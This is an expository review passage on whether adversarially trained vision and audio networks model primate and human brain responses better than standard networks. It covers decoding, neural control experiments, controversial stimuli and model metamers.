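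Some of that agreement may come from similarities in architecture and training. Qian and colleagues found that standard networks of the same architectural family agree much more than those of different families. Of the ten robust networks listed, six are ResNets of various sizes and two are Swin transformers, so 16 of the 45 possible pairs come from the same family. Qian and colleagues also note that the robust networks were trained in similar ways. Nanda and colleagues had found that networks trained with different adversarial methods shared far fewer invariances than networks trained with the same one, so a more varied set of robust networks might agree less.

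The robust networks were much more similar to each other than to standard networks. This fits the low CKA that Nanda and colleagues measured between a robust and a standard network on ordinary photographs. Jones and colleagues found that a network becomes more similar to standard networks as it becomes more robust, which is harder to reconcile with this result. However, they used inverted images, on which standard networks also look dissimilar to one another.

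Adversarially trained networks agreed with the monkeys slightly less, on average, than standard networks did. The robust networks were also less accurate on unaltered ImageNet images, averaging about 70% compared with 76% for the standard ones, but this does not explain the difference. Among standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy agreed less with the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70), so if the robust networks had followed this trend, they would have agreed slightly more.

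This result does not fit easily with the usual explanation of why robust networks should be like brains. If a standard network's decision variable depends partly on non-robust features that monkeys ignore, removing those features should raise its correlation with the monkeys' decision variable, even if nothing else changes. The correlation did not rise, so either non-robust features contribute little to the decision variable on these images, or the features the network uses instead are no closer to what the monkeys use.

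There are reasons to interpret the low scores cautiously, however. Qian and colleagues applied the same procedure to raw pixels and got correlations of 0.15 and 0.20 with the two monkeys, more than half the networks' scores. A linear classifier using pixels alone separated the categories with 70% accuracy, and its weights for cars and chairs showed recognisable silhouettes. Part of every score in the table might therefore come from simple properties of the images, such as an object's outline. If a network came to represent these properties less and the monkeys' more abstract ones more, its score could stay the same.

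The gap between monkeys and standard networks does not seem to be an artefact of the measure. Varying the number of dimensions and the type of linear classifier made little difference. Qian and colleagues also converted the decoded responses into definite choices and computed Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two observers beyond chance. Kappa was 0.22 between the monkeys and 0.13 between monkeys and networks. The version of their paper published in March 2026 gives the same figures for the robust networks.

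They also checked this with naturalistic images and 168 neurons from one of the monkeys in the recordings that Ren and Bashivan had analysed. The decline with ImageNet accuracy appeared there too, with a correlation of −0.84, but this check covered only standard networks. Adding the robust ResNet-50s that Ren and Bashivan tested would show whether the two measures give conflicting results for the same networks and neurons.

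### Decoding human brain scans

The encoding models so far predict brain responses from a network's activations. A decoder does the reverse, usually to identify or reconstruct what a person was looking at. Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, tested whether a robust network's activations are easier to predict from brain responses.

Their standard network was the image half of CLIP, the model trained on images with captions, which represents each image as a list of 768 numbers. They compared it with four robust versions of the same network, made by continuing its training on attacked images with one of two methods. TeCoA trains the network to match attacked images to the right text labels. FARE uses no text and minimizes

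max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ₀ is the original network, φ the new one, x an image and z an attacked version of it. The new network thus learns to represent every attacked image as the original network represents the unaltered one. Each method had an L∞ budget of 2 or 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, which gives the numbers in names such as FARE-4.

Bok and colleagues used two collections of brain scans. The Natural Scenes Dataset has eight people's responses to photographs of everyday scenes, and its test set was 982 photographs that all eight saw. Generic Object Decoding has five people's responses to ImageNet photographs, and its 50 test images came from categories absent from the training images. For each person, a linear decoder predicted the 768 numbers from voxels, and the researchers checked how often the right test image was closest to the prediction. Guessing would succeed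 0.1% of the time in the first collection and 2% in the second.

They trained the decoder either by ridge regression or contrastively. Contrastive training pulls each prediction towards its own target and pushes it away from the targets of other images, which suits the retrieval task better.

| Network | Natural Scenes, contrastive | Natural Scenes, ridge | Generic Object, contrastive | Generic Object, ridge |
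|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 20% | 4% | 29% | 8% |
| FARE-2 | 30% | 7% | 34% | 10% |
| FARE-4 | 33% | 7% | 37% | 6% |
| TeCoA-2 | 27% | 8% | 42% | 12% |
| TeCoA-4 | 30% | 10% | 52% | 17% |

With contrastive training, every robust version beat standard CLIP for all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. In the table, only FARE-4 with ridge regression on the smaller collection scored below standard CLIP, by two points, which is one image out of 50.

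The robust networks were also more similar to the brain scans on measures that don't use a decoder. Representational similarity analysis computes how differently each system responds to every pair of images, then correlates the two systems' sets of differences. Averaged over four people, this correlation was 0.29 for standard CLIP, 0.37 for FARE-4 and 0.43 for TeCoA-4. CKA rose less, from 0.42 for standard CLIP to 0.46 for FARE-4 and 0.48 for TeCoA-4.

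Bok and colleagues kept the architecture, the decoder and its settings the same, so the improvement must come from the change of target. They did not include a version of CLIP that had the same additional training without attacks. This is a gap for TeCoA, because further training on labelled categories might by itself make a network's representation easier to decode, particularly on a collection of single objects like the second one.

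The missing control hardly matters for FARE. With a perturbation budget of zero, z can only be x, so the original network already has a loss of zero and training would not change it. The control would therefore be standard CLIP itself. This makes FARE's improvement on the Natural Scenes Dataset, from 20% to 33%, good evidence that adversarial perturbations in training make the representation easier to decode.

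The study does not show which part of the brain is responsible for the improvement. For the Natural Scenes Dataset, Bok and colleagues selected voxels by how reliable their responses were, without separating them by area. For the other dataset, they used the whole visual cortex. Since robust networks predict V1 better than standard ones, early visual areas could account for some or all of the improvement.

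Bok and colleagues also tested which parts of each image mattered to the match between decoded and actual representations by covering small patches and measuring how much the match deteriorated. The most important 1% of pixels for standard CLIP barely overlapped with the most important 1% for any robust version, and the overall pixel rankings had average correlations of only 0.25 to 0.43. In selected examples, the robust versions relied more on the objects and less on the background, but the researchers found no clear statistical evidence of this across the test images. They point out that people use background too, so a shift towards objects would not necessarily make a network more humanlike.

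### Which parts of the response a model recovers

One score for a whole brain area can hide which parts of the response a network predicts. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for separating these parts, called a target-space recovery profile.

If an area has 600 voxels, its response to an image is a point in a 600-dimensional space. Most directions in this space contain little except noise. To find the directions that carry signal, Nakamura and colleagues randomly divided the repeated presentations of each image into two groups and averaged the responses within each group. They then predicted one average from the other with a regression limited to a few dimensions, so the predictions varied along only a few directions. Across 20 random divisions, some directions appeared nearly every time and others only occasionally. The method gives each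 direction u_j a weight ω_j according to how consistently it appeared.

The next step is to predict the same voxels from a network or from another person's brain. Let the columns of Q be perpendicular directions of length one that span the predictions. The coverage of u_j is

c_j = ‖Qᵀu_j‖²

which is 1 if the predictions can vary along u_j and 0 if they are perpendicular to it. The profile gives the weighted average coverage of the first k directions:

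C_k = Σ ω_j c_j / Σ ω_j, with both sums running from j = 1 to k

Suppose an area has three reliable directions, with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A network whose predictions cover the first and third has a C₂ of 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, while one whose predictions cover the first and second has a C₂ of 1. The two networks could still have the same average accuracy over voxels, for instance if the second network predicts the first direction less precisely.

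Nakamura and colleagues applied this to the Natural Scenes Dataset, using the areas from V1 to human V4 and 515 images that all eight people had seen repeatedly. The first three directions had 89% of the total weight on average. When the prediction came from another person's brain, coverage was 0.96 for the first direction and 0.87 for the first ten together.

In 29 cases, a network trained on ImageNet and an untrained network of the same architecture differed in prediction accuracy by at most 0.01, but average coverage was 0.15 higher for the trained networks. In 21 of these cases, the trained network's advantage in coverage was larger than 90% of the differences between pairs of human brains matched for accuracy in the same way. A trained and an untrained network can therefore have nearly the same encoding score even though the trained one covers the reliable directions more fully.

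Coverage measures only whether predictions can vary along a direction, not whether they are accurate there. It also tends to be higher when a regression uses more dimensions. When Nakamura and colleagues limited every regression to two or three dimensions, the trained networks still had an advantage, but a smaller one. Coverage is therefore best used alongside prediction accuracy. For robust networks, neither a gain in neural predictivity nor the lack of one shows which parts of the brain's response they capture.

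### How adversarial training can help on one measure and not another

The measures give weight to different dimensions of the neural response:

| Measure | Dimensions that count most | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Neural predictivity | Those that make each recorded neuron's response vary most across the images | Higher in V4 |
| Decision variable correlation | The one that separates each pair of categories | No gain in V4 and IT combined |
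| Representational similarity analysis and CKA | Those with large variance in both the brain and the network | Higher in visual cortex as a whole |
| Image retrieval | Those that distinguish one image from another in the network | Higher in visual cortex as a whole |

The first two can easily diverge. In the images that Ren and Bashivan used, objects varied in position, size and angle, which all affect V4 neurons but are unrelated to category. Suppose a neuron's response is the sum of two uncorrelated parts, one with variance 9 that depends on the object's position and one with variance 1 that depends on how much the object looks like a car. If adversarial training raises the share of the first part's variance that a network predicts from 50% to 70%, and leaves the share for the second part at 10%, the neuron's R² rises from 0.46 to 0.64. The decision variable correlation for cars does not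 change, because it depends only on the second part.

Decoding can improve for a different reason. A network might have two units, one that follows the brain's response exactly and one that follows a non-robust feature with no counterpart in the brain. An encoding model can give the second unit zero weight, but a decoder has to predict both units and cannot predict the second. If adversarial training removes that unit, decoding improves even though the network has gained no features that the brain has. The CLIP results are what one would expect if robust networks mainly have fewer features that brains lack. That would make them more similar to brains without capturing more of what neurons do.

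The retrieval results at least rule out the possibility that the robust versions of CLIP are easy to decode only because they represent something as simple as an image's brightness. Brightness would be very easy to decode, but it isn't enough to pick the right photograph out of 982, so these networks must keep enough detail to tell the photographs apart.

The studies also differ in ways unrelated to the measures. Ren and Bashivan used the best layer for each neuron, while Qian and colleagues used only the last layer before the output, where images already cluster by category and V4 neurons are unlikely to have their closest match. The perturbation budgets differ too. Ren and Bashivan found the best predictions at intermediate budgets, and networks built to do well on a robustness benchmark were probably trained with larger ones. Neither study that found a gain found it in IT.

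Varying one of these at a time would show which matters. The most informative test would be to compute decision variable correlation at every layer of ResNet-50s trained with different budgets, separately for V4 and IT. If mildly robust networks came closer to the monkeys in their middle layers, the choice of layers and networks would explain the disagreement. If they didn't, adversarial training would be improving predictions of V4 through dimensions that don't help tell objects apart.

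## Stimuli designed to separate robust from standard models

Robust and standard networks often predict nearly the same brain responses to natural images and sounds, which makes these stimuli a poor test of which network models the brain better. Several groups have therefore synthesized images and sounds for which the predictions differ, then recorded responses from people or monkeys. The robust networks predicted these responses much better, although part of their advantage may come from how the researchers made the stimuli.

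### Why natural stimuli hide the difference

In the earlier example with a cat, a dog, a lorry and a ship, a unit that detects fur and a unit that detects ears respond identically. An encoding model fitted to either unit would predict an ear-detecting neuron perfectly, even though one model is wrong. Images of a fur coat and a plastic toy cat would show which one, unlike more photographs of animals and vehicles, because the models make opposite predictions for the coat and the toy.

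More generally, if two models' predictions have a correlation of c, their correlations with the neural response can differ by at most √(2(1 − c)). With c at 0.99, the limit is 0.14. The actual difference will usually be much smaller, because it reaches the limit only if the neuron's response depends solely on the difference between the two predictions. Fitting also tends to raise c, since the regression weights each network's features to best predict the same recordings.

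In an early example from hearing research, Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018, *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli*) synthesized sounds that matched natural ones in the features of a traditional auditory model. Primary auditory cortex responded to both sets in the same way, but regions selective for speech or music responded very differently, so the model was missing something that affects responses in those regions. This failure was harder to see when the model was tested on natural sounds, because features correlate across them.

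McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, looked for hidden differences by attacking the encoding models themselves. They fitted 14 pre-trained networks, and ResNet-50s with different amounts of adversarial training, to four people's scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset. They used three areas, which respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. The networks predicted held-out responses about equally well. For each voxel, McNeal and Ratan Murty then measured

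s = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | r̂(x + δ) − r̂(x) |

where r̂ is the encoding model's prediction. At an L2 budget of 5, which was too small for people to notice in a pilot experiment, the standard networks' predictions changed greatly. One network's prediction for a face moved well outside the expected range, while shuffled noise of the same size had little or no effect. The robust networks' predictions were much more stable. Perturbations computed for one standard network also often failed to affect another, so models with the same score relied on different features.

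These results show that fitting a network to brain data does not remove its fragility. They don't show which model is right, because there were no new recordings and nobody knew how the voxels would respond to these perturbations. McNeal and Ratan Murty assume that the brain's responses barely change when a person doesn't notice a perturbation, which is plausible but needs testing.

### Sounds that decorrelate two models' predictions

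A controversial stimulus is optimized so that two models make conflicting predictions about it. Tal Golan and colleagues used such images in 2020 to compare networks with human judgments. The method is harder to apply to brain scans, which record thousands of voxels at once, because experimenters can't play a separate set of sounds for each voxel.

In *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025) synthesized a single set of sounds to work for the whole auditory cortex. They started with a convolutional network that recognizes spoken words against background noise, and a robust version of it. The attacks in the robust version's adversarial training altered the cochleagram, with an L2 budget of 1. A cochleagram is a map of a sound's energy over time and frequency that imitates the output of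 the inner ear.

They fitted encoding models to scans of 30 people from two earlier studies, using ridge regression and the best layer for each voxel. On natural sounds held out from fitting, the standard and robust models were almost equally accurate. Their predictions were very highly correlated, nearly as much as those of a single network fitted twice on different sounds. The natural sounds therefore could not have revealed much difference between the models, even if there was one.

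To find better sounds, Skrill and colleagues kept both models fixed and adjusted the sounds S to minimize

L(S) = Σᵢ ( cov(aᵢ, bᵢ)² + ½ [ (var(aᵢ) − Vᵢ)² + (var(bᵢ) − Vᵢ)² ] )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the standard and robust models' predictions for voxel i across the sounds, and the sum runs over all voxels. The first term pushes the covariance of the two predictions towards zero. Silent stimuli would also give zero covariance, since every prediction would be constant, so the other terms push each model's predictions to vary. The target variance Vᵢ was five times the variance for natural sounds. Skrill and colleagues didn't need to reach this target, but they wanted responses large enough to stand out from the scanner's noise.

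With four sounds, for example, one model might predict (1, 1, −1, −1) and the other (1, −1, 1, −1). The covariance of these predictions is zero, so the squares of the two models' correlations with the real response can add up to at most 1. If one model has a correlation of 0.8, the other cannot exceed 0.6. The two correlations could still be equal, at any value up to about 0.71.

The synthesized sounds included speech-like tones, noise of varying loudness, and dense clouds of tones. Skrill and colleagues checked them on scans of 20 people whose voxels they had not used to synthesize the sounds. The two models' predictions were less correlated for these sounds than for natural sounds in nearly every voxel of each person, and in every voxel of the group average.

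They then scanned six new people while they listened to natural and controversial sounds. As before, they fitted the encoding models on natural sounds only. The two models were again equally accurate on held-out natural sounds. On the controversial sounds, the standard model's accuracy fell to near zero throughout auditory cortex, while the robust model was slightly more accurate than on natural sounds, probably because the responses varied more.

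*Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2026) confirmed that the robust model did substantially better in every region tested. Cortical responses to the natural and synthesized sounds varied along the same few interpretable dimensions, which suggests that the cortex did not respond abnormally to the synthesized sounds, strange as they were. The robust encoding model reproduced these dimensions.

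The loss is symmetric between the two models, but the gradient-based search for sounds may still favor the robust one. A small change to a sound can alter the standard network's predictions far more than the robust network's, so the easiest way to separate the predictions may be to add non-robust features that only the standard network responds to. If auditory cortex doesn't respond to them either, the standard model will mispredict the brain's responses to these sounds. That would be a real fault in it as a model of the brain, but its near-zero score would apply only to sounds chosen to expose that fault, and it could do much better on other unfamiliar sounds. The comparison also covers just one pair of networks, with one architecture and one task.

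### Controlling neurons with feature accentuation

In vision, researchers have tested whether they can use a model to change a neuron's firing by a chosen amount. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this parametric control in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. They compared a standard and a robust ResNet-50 using electrodes in two macaques' face patches, which are clusters of neurons in IT that respond most strongly to faces.

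Their method, feature accentuation, starts from a natural photograph and exaggerates or suppresses whatever the encoding model relies on:

1. Record responses to 800 natural images, and fit an encoding model from each network to each recording site.
2. Pick a seed image and 11 target responses, some above the model's prediction for the seed and some below it.
3. Follow the gradient of the model's prediction back to the pixels, and adjust the seed until the prediction reaches each target in turn.
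4. Repeat this for ten seeds and both networks, then show the images to the monkey the next day and compare its responses with the targets.

The gradient passes through every layer of the network, so the images depend on both which features the regression selected and how the network computes them. The method uses no separate image generator that might make the images look more natural than the model warrants.

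The two networks predicted many sites almost equally well on ordinary photographs. *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* (2025) reports the same result with both ridge regression and lasso, which sets many weights to zero, so the result does not depend on one fitting method. Prince and colleagues continued with the five most reliable sites in each monkey. The table shows the correlation between target and measured responses, averaged over seeds and sites, with the standard deviation across sites.

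| Monkey | Images from the robust network | Images from the standard network |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.855 ± 0.055 | 0.470 ± 0.116 |
| Second | 0.711 ± 0.123 | 0.308 ± 0.189 |

A correlation does not measure how much the firing changed. If firing rose in perfect proportion to the targets but by only a tenth of the predicted amount, the correlation would still be 1 in the absence of noise. With noise, smaller changes give lower correlations. If the response is a straight line plus noise, the correlation is

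r = s / √(s² + n²)

where s is the standard deviation of the changes in firing that the images cause, and n that of the noise. The ratio s/n is then r/√(1 − r²). For the first monkey it is 1.65 with the robust network's images and 0.53 with the standard network's. For the second it is 1.01 and 0.32. By this rough calculation, the robust network's images changed firing about three times as much in both monkeys, and the second monkey's lower correlations come from a worse ratio of signal to noise for both networks.

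The robust network's images emphasized the contours of faces, while the standard network's mostly changed local textures such as hair and fur.

Prince and colleagues then made controversial images, for which one network predicted high firing and the other predicted suppression. In both monkeys, only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses. This is good evidence that the robust network is closer to these neurons, but it doesn't show how close. The networks made opposite predictions, so any success for one was a failure for the other. Skrill and colleagues used sounds for which the models' predictions were uncorrelated, so each model could succeed or fail separately.

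### More networks and more areas

Two networks and ten recording sites are a narrow basis for a general claim about adversarial training. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a wider comparison, with recordings from five macaques in V4, anterior IT and V3, an area between V2 and V4. The ten networks included AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers, and some were adversarially trained. The procedure was much the same, with about 1,000 natural images for fitting, then ten seeds and 11 target levels ranging from below to beyond the responses that natural images evoked.

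All the networks except AlexNet predicted responses to natural images about equally well, but the images they produced differed greatly. Images from the adversarially trained ResNet and vision transformer consistently changed firing as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. These images looked more "shape-like", and those from the other networks more "texture-like". The advantage of adversarial training therefore extends to a second architecture and beyond face patches, though the researchers again chose the most reliable sites.

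*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three findings from this line of work. Accurately predicting neural responses does not guarantee being able to control them. Models that fail at control tend to change images at high spatial frequencies, to which the neurons respond less. Some models whose own images cannot drive neurons can still predict which of another model's images will.

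The last finding is the most surprising, because a model that lacked the features a neuron responds to should also fail on other models' images. The model's success on those images suggests that it has the right features, along with others that the neuron does not respond to.

### How an accurate model can fail at control

Wang and colleagues explain all three findings with linear regression. An encoding model's prediction is w · x, where x is the list of a network's features for an image and w is the list of fitted weights. The less a feature varies across natural images, the less an error in its weight affects predictions on them. But to control a neuron, the experimenter changes the features in the direction of w, so an error in a weight has its full effect even if the feature hardly varies across natural images.

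Suppose a neuron responds only to the outline of a face, while the network represents both the outline and a fine texture. Across natural images the two features are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The true weights are (1, 0), but the regression arrives at (1, 3). The correlation between the predicted and true responses is then

1 / √(1 + 3² × 0.01) = 0.96

so the model looks excellent. Now change an image's features by (0.1, 0.3), a small step in the direction of the fitted weights. The model predicts a change of 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1, but the neuron's response changes by only 0.1, a tenth of the prediction. Three times as much of the step has gone into texture as into outline, which is why the images from such a model look textured.

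A model with the right weights changes only the outline. For a step of (1, 0), the faulty model also correctly predicts a change of 1. The faulty model can therefore evaluate the other model's images even though it can't generate good ones.

Noisy data can easily produce an error of 3 in a weight. In ordinary regression with uncorrelated features, the typical error in a weight is σ/√(Nv), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, N is the number of images and v is the variance of the feature. With 100 images and a σ of 3, the error is 0.3 for the outline and 3 for the texture. In natural images, fine patterns vary much less than coarse ones, so their weights are the least certain. A real network has thousands of features. Wang and colleagues use random matrix theory, which describes the behaviour of large tables of random numbers, to predict which combinations of features will have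 the largest errors for a given number of images and level of noise.

The penalty in ridge regression reduces this error because it shrinks the weights of low-variance features the most. In the example with 100 images, a penalty of 1 changes the fitted weights to about (0.99, 1.5). The correlation on natural images rises from 0.96 to 0.99, and the neuron shows 31% of the predicted change instead of 10%. A stronger penalty would improve control further, but experimenters normally choose the penalty that best predicts natural responses, and those predictions can barely improve.

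The theory is about regression, but extending the example shows how adversarial training could improve control. Suppose training makes the texture unit respond a tenth as strongly to the same texture. Without a penalty, the regression would compensate by making the unit's weight ten times larger. With a penalty of 1, the weight is only about 0.3, so a given change in texture alters the prediction by a fiftieth of what it did before. Optimizing the image now changes almost only the outline, and the neuron responds almost exactly as predicted. On natural images, the correlation rises only from 0.99 to nearly 1, which would be hard to detect in real recordings.

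In this example, the network becomes much better at controlling the neuron because it responds less to something the neuron ignores. It doesn't gain any feature that the neuron has. The same explanation fits the finding that robust CLIP networks are easier to decode from brain scans, and it would explain how a standard model can fail with its own images but evaluate other models' images well.

### Changing some neurons and leaving others alone

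In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) aimed to change the activity of chosen sites in IT without affecting other recorded sites. This is a stricter goal than making one neuron fire more, because an image that does that might also make all its neighbours fire more. For example, adding a face to a picture might have this effect if the neurons all respond to faces.

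They ran six experiments in three macaques. On the first day, they recorded responses to natural images, usually at ten sites. Overnight they fitted a network to these responses and used it to design a small perturbation for each photograph in a new set. On the second day, they recorded responses to the new photographs with and without the perturbations.

Let m be the list of changes in response across the sites, and u the intended direction of change, scaled to length one. The intended effect and the side effect are

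m · u and m − (m · u)u

Suppose the goal is to raise the response at the first of two sites without changing the second. If the measured changes are (3, 1), the intended effect is 3 and the side effect is (0, 1). Gaziv and colleagues measured both in units of σ, the normal spread of responses to natural images, after adjusting for correlations between sites. They also scaled the side effect so that recording from more sites wouldn't by itself make it larger.

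In one experiment, image perturbations targeting three of seven sites, one at a time, raised the targeted site's activity by 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ on average, with little change at the other sites. The first site fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second in response to the unaltered photographs and at an average of 514 in response to the perturbed ones.

Directions that combined several sites were harder to move in. In four experiments with ten such directions each, the intended effect was typically 2.7σ, about 2.5 times the side effect on individual images and 4.9 times the side effect that remained after averaging over images. The network generally predicted which directions would be easier to move in, but overestimated both the size and the precision of the effect. Under the regression theory, we would expect such overestimation from any model with errors in its weights, because optimizing an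 image favours the changes whose effects the model overestimates.

The perturbations also worked under conditions closer to everyday viewing. Gaziv and colleagues took twelve photographs with a smartphone and showed each as a rapid sequence of eight crops, to imitate how the eyes jump around a scene. They then tried to produce the letters "MIT" as a pattern of neural activity. Each column of the logo was a separate target across six dimensions of the population's response. The letters were recognizable in the recordings, though less clean than in the network's predictions.

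McNeal and Ratan Murty list this study among those that used adversarially trained networks. The study shows how precisely such a model can control IT, but the experiments used only one model, so they don't show that a standard network would have done worse.

McNeal and Ratan Murty assume that the brain's responses are stable when a person notices no change. Gaziv and colleagues' results bear on this assumption, because some perturbations they describe as nearly imperceptible pushed IT neurons far beyond their usual range. McNeal and Ratan Murty call the same kind of stimulus perceptible, so the two groups disagree about how visible the changes are. If Gaziv and colleagues are right, a good model of IT should be highly sensitive to some small perturbations, and low sensitivity by itself is not evidence of a better model.

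### Better features or smoother images?

Robust networks may have an advantage at controlling neurons because optimizing an image through them produces smoother images. A standard network's gradients tend to add fine, low-contrast patterns, while a robust network's tend to add visible contours. Contours would probably change the firing of many visual neurons, and a more distinct face would almost certainly change the firing of neurons in face patches. The difference between 0.855 and 0.470 could therefore partly reflect the quality of the images rather than how well each network modeled the particular neurons.

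The comparisons so far don't rule this out. None of them limited the standard networks to coarse changes, and none included networks like Jang and Tong's, which became sensitive to coarse patterns through blur training but hardly more robust. If images made in either way controlled neurons as well as a robust network's images do, resistance to attack would not be what matters. Wang and colleagues suggest modifying feature accentuation to keep its results closer to natural images. That might let some standard networks succeed, since several can already recognize effective images made by other models.

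Smoothness cannot be the whole explanation, because in some tests both networks predicted responses to the same stimuli. The controversial sounds and images are examples, although the networks being compared helped to shape them. Ren and Bashivan's study of V4 is a more neutral case, because its synthetic images came from AlexNet. On those images, a mildly robust ResNet-50 predicted responses better than a standard one. This advantage must come from the fitted model, either because its features are closer to those of V4 or because it gives less weight to patterns that V4 ignores.

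## Whether people and robust networks recognise the same things

Neural recordings sample a small part of the visual or auditory system and don't show what a person recognises. Researchers can ask people directly what they recognise in images and sounds made to test a particular network. People recognise stimuli made from the internal activations of robust networks more often than those made from standard ones. Fairly small image changes designed with a robust network also often change the object people report. But when two robust networks classify the same image differently, people agree with each about half the time.

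### Model metamers

A model metamer is a stimulus that produces almost the same response in a chosen layer of a model as a natural stimulus does. The inverted images that Jones and colleagues used are one kind. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made metamers for many layers of vision and speech networks and asked people to identify them.

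The researchers made each metamer by image inversion, starting from white noise and taking 24,000 steps. Each layer in these networks depends only on the layers before it, so a match at one layer produces a match at all later ones, including the output, though earlier layers can still respond differently. Metamers made at a given layer therefore show what the network has discarded by that point. The researchers kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than those of randomly paired natural stimuli matched each other, and if the network put it in the same class as the original.

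If the network discards only what people don't need for recognition, people should be able to recognise its metamers. Feather and colleagues did not require a metamer to look or sound identical to the original. A person can tell two photographs of the same dog apart by details that don't help to name it, and training a network only to name objects does not require it to keep those details.

The metamer test only detects changes that affect what people recognise but not how the network responds. A network that passed its input on unchanged would get a perfect score, because its metamers would be copies of the originals. Adversarial attacks look for the opposite, changes that alter the network's response but that people ignore.

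Adversarial training doesn't necessarily make a network's metamers recognisable to people, because a network can be robust without having recognisable metamers. Suppose a network distinguishes frogs from ships by the average greenness of the image. An attack that changes each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 can't change that average by more than 8, so the network is robust as long as the frog images are much greener than the ship images. But green noise with the same average greenness as a frog image is a metamer of that image, and nobody would recognise the noise as a frog.

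### How well people recognise them

In the vision experiments, people saw an image for 300 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven, so someone guessing would be right 6% of the time. On natural images, people were right about 89% of the time in a laboratory pilot and at least as often online. In the hearing experiments, people heard two seconds of speech and identified the middle word from a list of 793. They identified about 86% of the words in natural speech, and someone guessing would almost never be right. Most experiments had about 20 participants.

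For all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments, people's recognition of the metamers fell from layer to layer and was close to chance at the last layers. Most metamers from late layers looked like noise, and people's errors on them showed no consistent pattern. The results were the same for two standard speech networks, for vision networks trained without labels, and for networks trained on images with altered textures to make them rely more on shape.

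Adversarial training made the metamers of every robust vision network more recognisable to people than those of the standard network with the same architecture. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect, so the improvement depends on the perturbations being adversarial, not just on extra variety in the training images. People still recognised the robust networks' late-layer metamers less often than natural images. The test also overstates how closely the networks match people, because a person choosing among 16 categories can pick the right one from a badly distorted image.

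The metamers of robust networks look smoother, which might be enough to make them easier to recognise. The same question arose about the images that robust networks generate to control neurons. Feather and colleagues tested this for metamers by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels when they made metamers from a standard AlexNet. These smoother metamers were easier to recognise than those made without the penalty but harder than those from a robust AlexNet, so smoothness explains at most part of the advantage. The comparison is imperfect because the penalty also made the metamers' activations match those of the natural images less closely.

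Adversarial training with perturbations to the sound wave made metamers more recognisable in four of five auditory networks. Perturbations to the cochleagram made them more recognisable in every network, and by a larger amount. Skrill and colleagues' robust network was trained with cochleagram perturbations, so their results might have been weaker with perturbations to the sound wave.

### Recognition does not follow the degree of robustness

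Across 26 vision networks, accuracy under attack correlated at 0.73 with how well people recognised metamers from the final layer. As in the V1 study by Kong and colleagues, this mostly reflects the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks from a robustness benchmark, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant. With so few networks, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.6, so greater robustness may still make metamers somewhat more recognisable to people.

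Clearer evidence comes from two modified versions of AlexNet that were equally robust to attack, and more robust than the ordinary AlexNet. One blurs its activations slightly before reducing their resolution, which prevents fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones (aliasing). The other begins with a fixed, noisy imitation of V1. People recognised the metamers of the first far more often, mainly those from its middle layers. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself makes metamers recognisable.

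Measuring how well networks predict neural responses did not reveal these differences either. For each of four areas of monkey visual cortex, the researchers took the layer that best predicted the neurons' responses and compared its score with how well people recognised metamers from that layer. None of the correlations was significant after correction for multiple tests. People could not recognise metamers from the late layers of the networks that ranked first, second and fourth on Brain-Score at the time of the experiments. For speech networks, the correlation between metamer recognition and prediction of responses in auditory cortex as a whole was −0.06.

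### Metamers that other networks recognise

Feather and colleagues also presented each network's metamers to all the other networks in the same modality. The other networks generally misclassified late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50 but did better on those from robust versions. The other networks' average accuracy closely followed human accuracy across 219 layers of vision networks and 144 layers of speech networks.

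This suggests that much of what a standard network ignores is peculiar to that network, and adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities. If the training had mainly made robust networks ignore new things that other networks don't, other networks should have recognised their metamers less often, not more. The result fits the shared-invariance scores of Nanda and colleagues. It also connects robust networks' similarity to each other with their similarity to people, because when a network stops ignoring differences that people and other networks notice, both can recognise its metamers.

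However, the correlation over all layers is high partly because metamers from early layers look almost the same as the originals, so both people and networks recognise them. The late layers alone would be a harder test.

Each person might also have invariances that other people don't share. Researchers can't check this by generating metamers for a person, because the procedure needs access to every activation. Feather and colleagues think such invariances are avoidable in a recognition system, because fairly simple changes to a network's training or architecture reduced them.

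### Changing what people report

Metamers test what a network ignores. To test what it responds to, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023, *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*) used networks to design small changes to photographs and measured whether people's answers changed too.

Gaziv and colleagues estimated that people can still recognise images after random changes with an L2 size of up to about 30. For images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, with each value between 0 and 1, the largest possible L2 distance between two images is 388, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, a change of 30 alters each by about 0.077, or 20 on the scale of 0 to 255. People can see a change of this size, and it is ten times the largest change allowed in training the study's main robust network, though it is small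 compared with the distance between photographs.

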